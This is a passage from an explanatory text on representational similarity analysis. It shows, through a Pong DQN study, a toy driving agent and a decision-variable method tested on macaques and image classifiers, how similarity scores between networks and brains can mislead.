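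- paddle: 4, 5, 3, 9, 1, 8

The rank correlation is now −0.54. Cross and colleagues took their frames from ordinary games and combined the ball and both paddles in one matrix, so their result cannot show whether the brain and the DQN were tracking the same object. Frames with the paddle in unusual places would help test this.

Similarity can also be a poor guide to what matters for behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues (2024, 2025) found that simple features can dominate a network's representation even when more complex features matter just as much to its output. For example, a driving agent might have the activations *u*₁ = 5 × (night) and *u*₂ = (pedestrian ahead), where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Its braking output is *u*₁/5 + *u*₂, so darkness and a pedestrian affect braking equally. The table gives the distances between four scenes, by day and by night, with and without a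 pedestrian, for this agent, two simpler systems and a person who gives both features equal weight.

| The two scenes differ in | Pairs | Agent | Light only | Pedestrian only | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Light | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 5.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The agent's distances have a rank correlation of 0.87 with those of the system that represents only light and 0 with those of the system that represents only pedestrians. A researcher who relied on RSA would conclude that the agent ignores pedestrians, although they affect its braking as much as darkness does.

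The last three columns show another problem, which is that two systems can get the same score by matching different parts of the person's judgement. The light-only and pedestrian-only systems each have a correlation of 0.5 with the person, but −0.5 with each other. Something similar may happen in comparisons with the brain. In *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used different prompts to separate what reasoning and action contributed to a model's match with the brain activity of people playing Atari-style games. In models built to choose actions, the unique contribution of action was 25.6% and that of reasoning was −8.2%, a difference that one overall score would hide. They did not find this pattern in vision-language models.

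### Connecting a score to a concept

A high RSA score doesn't identify which concept a network represents, because it summarises every feature that makes the situations alike or different. The score of 0.77 in the first example doesn't show that the network represents "pedestrian", since the network might instead represent how much of the road is blocked.

To test for a particular concept, a researcher can build a model matrix, which gives the similarities we would expect if a system represented only that concept. The matrix of ball and paddle positions in the Pong study is an example, though it combines several concepts. Separate matrices are more informative if the researcher fits them together. In the driving agent, the squared distance between any two scenes is exactly:

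25 × (light differs) + 1 × (pedestrian differs)

Fitting both matrices recovers the pedestrian signal that the rank correlation did not detect. The fit still requires scenes in which the two features vary independently. The weights of 25 and 1 describe the size of each signal, not its effect on braking. Model matrices also bring back the need for labelled concepts.

A low score is hard to interpret when the measurements are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach, for example by checking how well repeated measurements of the same brain agree. This is difficult when people play freely, because no two games are alike. Botos and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from differences between brain regions, since the signal may be clearer in some regions than in others. Showing everyone the same recorded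 game would allow repeated measurements, but the participants would be watching instead of playing.

Another approach compares only the information relevant to a decision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, note that RSA does not show which features a system uses to solve a task. For a choice such as cat or dog, they fit a linear classifier to each system's activations. Each picture's position along the classifier's axis is its decision variable, which measures how strongly the activations favour one answer. They then correlate the two systems' decision variables across pictures of the same class, so that two systems do not score highly just because both can tell cats from dogs.

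They also correct for noise by splitting each system's units into two halves:

corrected correlation = (average correlation between the systems) / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A system's reliability is the correlation between its two halves. The corrected similarity is the correlation between the two systems divided by the geometric mean of their reliabilities. If the systems correlate at 0.3 and have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the corrected value is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

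Qian and colleagues applied this to recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures, and to 43 image classifiers. The correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57, while the correlation between the classifiers and the monkeys averaged only 0.29. For images, too, better performance did not bring a more brain-like solution, as the more accurate classifiers tended to match the monkeys less well.

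In the driving example, a decision variable for braking would weight darkness and pedestrians equally, as the agent's behaviour does. The researcher could take this variable directly from the braking output. A fitted classifier would show only what a linear model can decode, which the agent may not use. The brain has no such output, so for people the researcher has to rely on a classifier or on a model of their choices.

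Cross and colleagues looked for brain activity that followed the DQN's value for its chosen action. They found it in movement-related areas in all six participants for Enduro, five for Pong and three for Space Invaders. This test links the network to decisions more closely than overall similarity does, but in ordinary games of Pong it still couldn't distinguish a player who watches the ball from one who watches the opponent's paddle.
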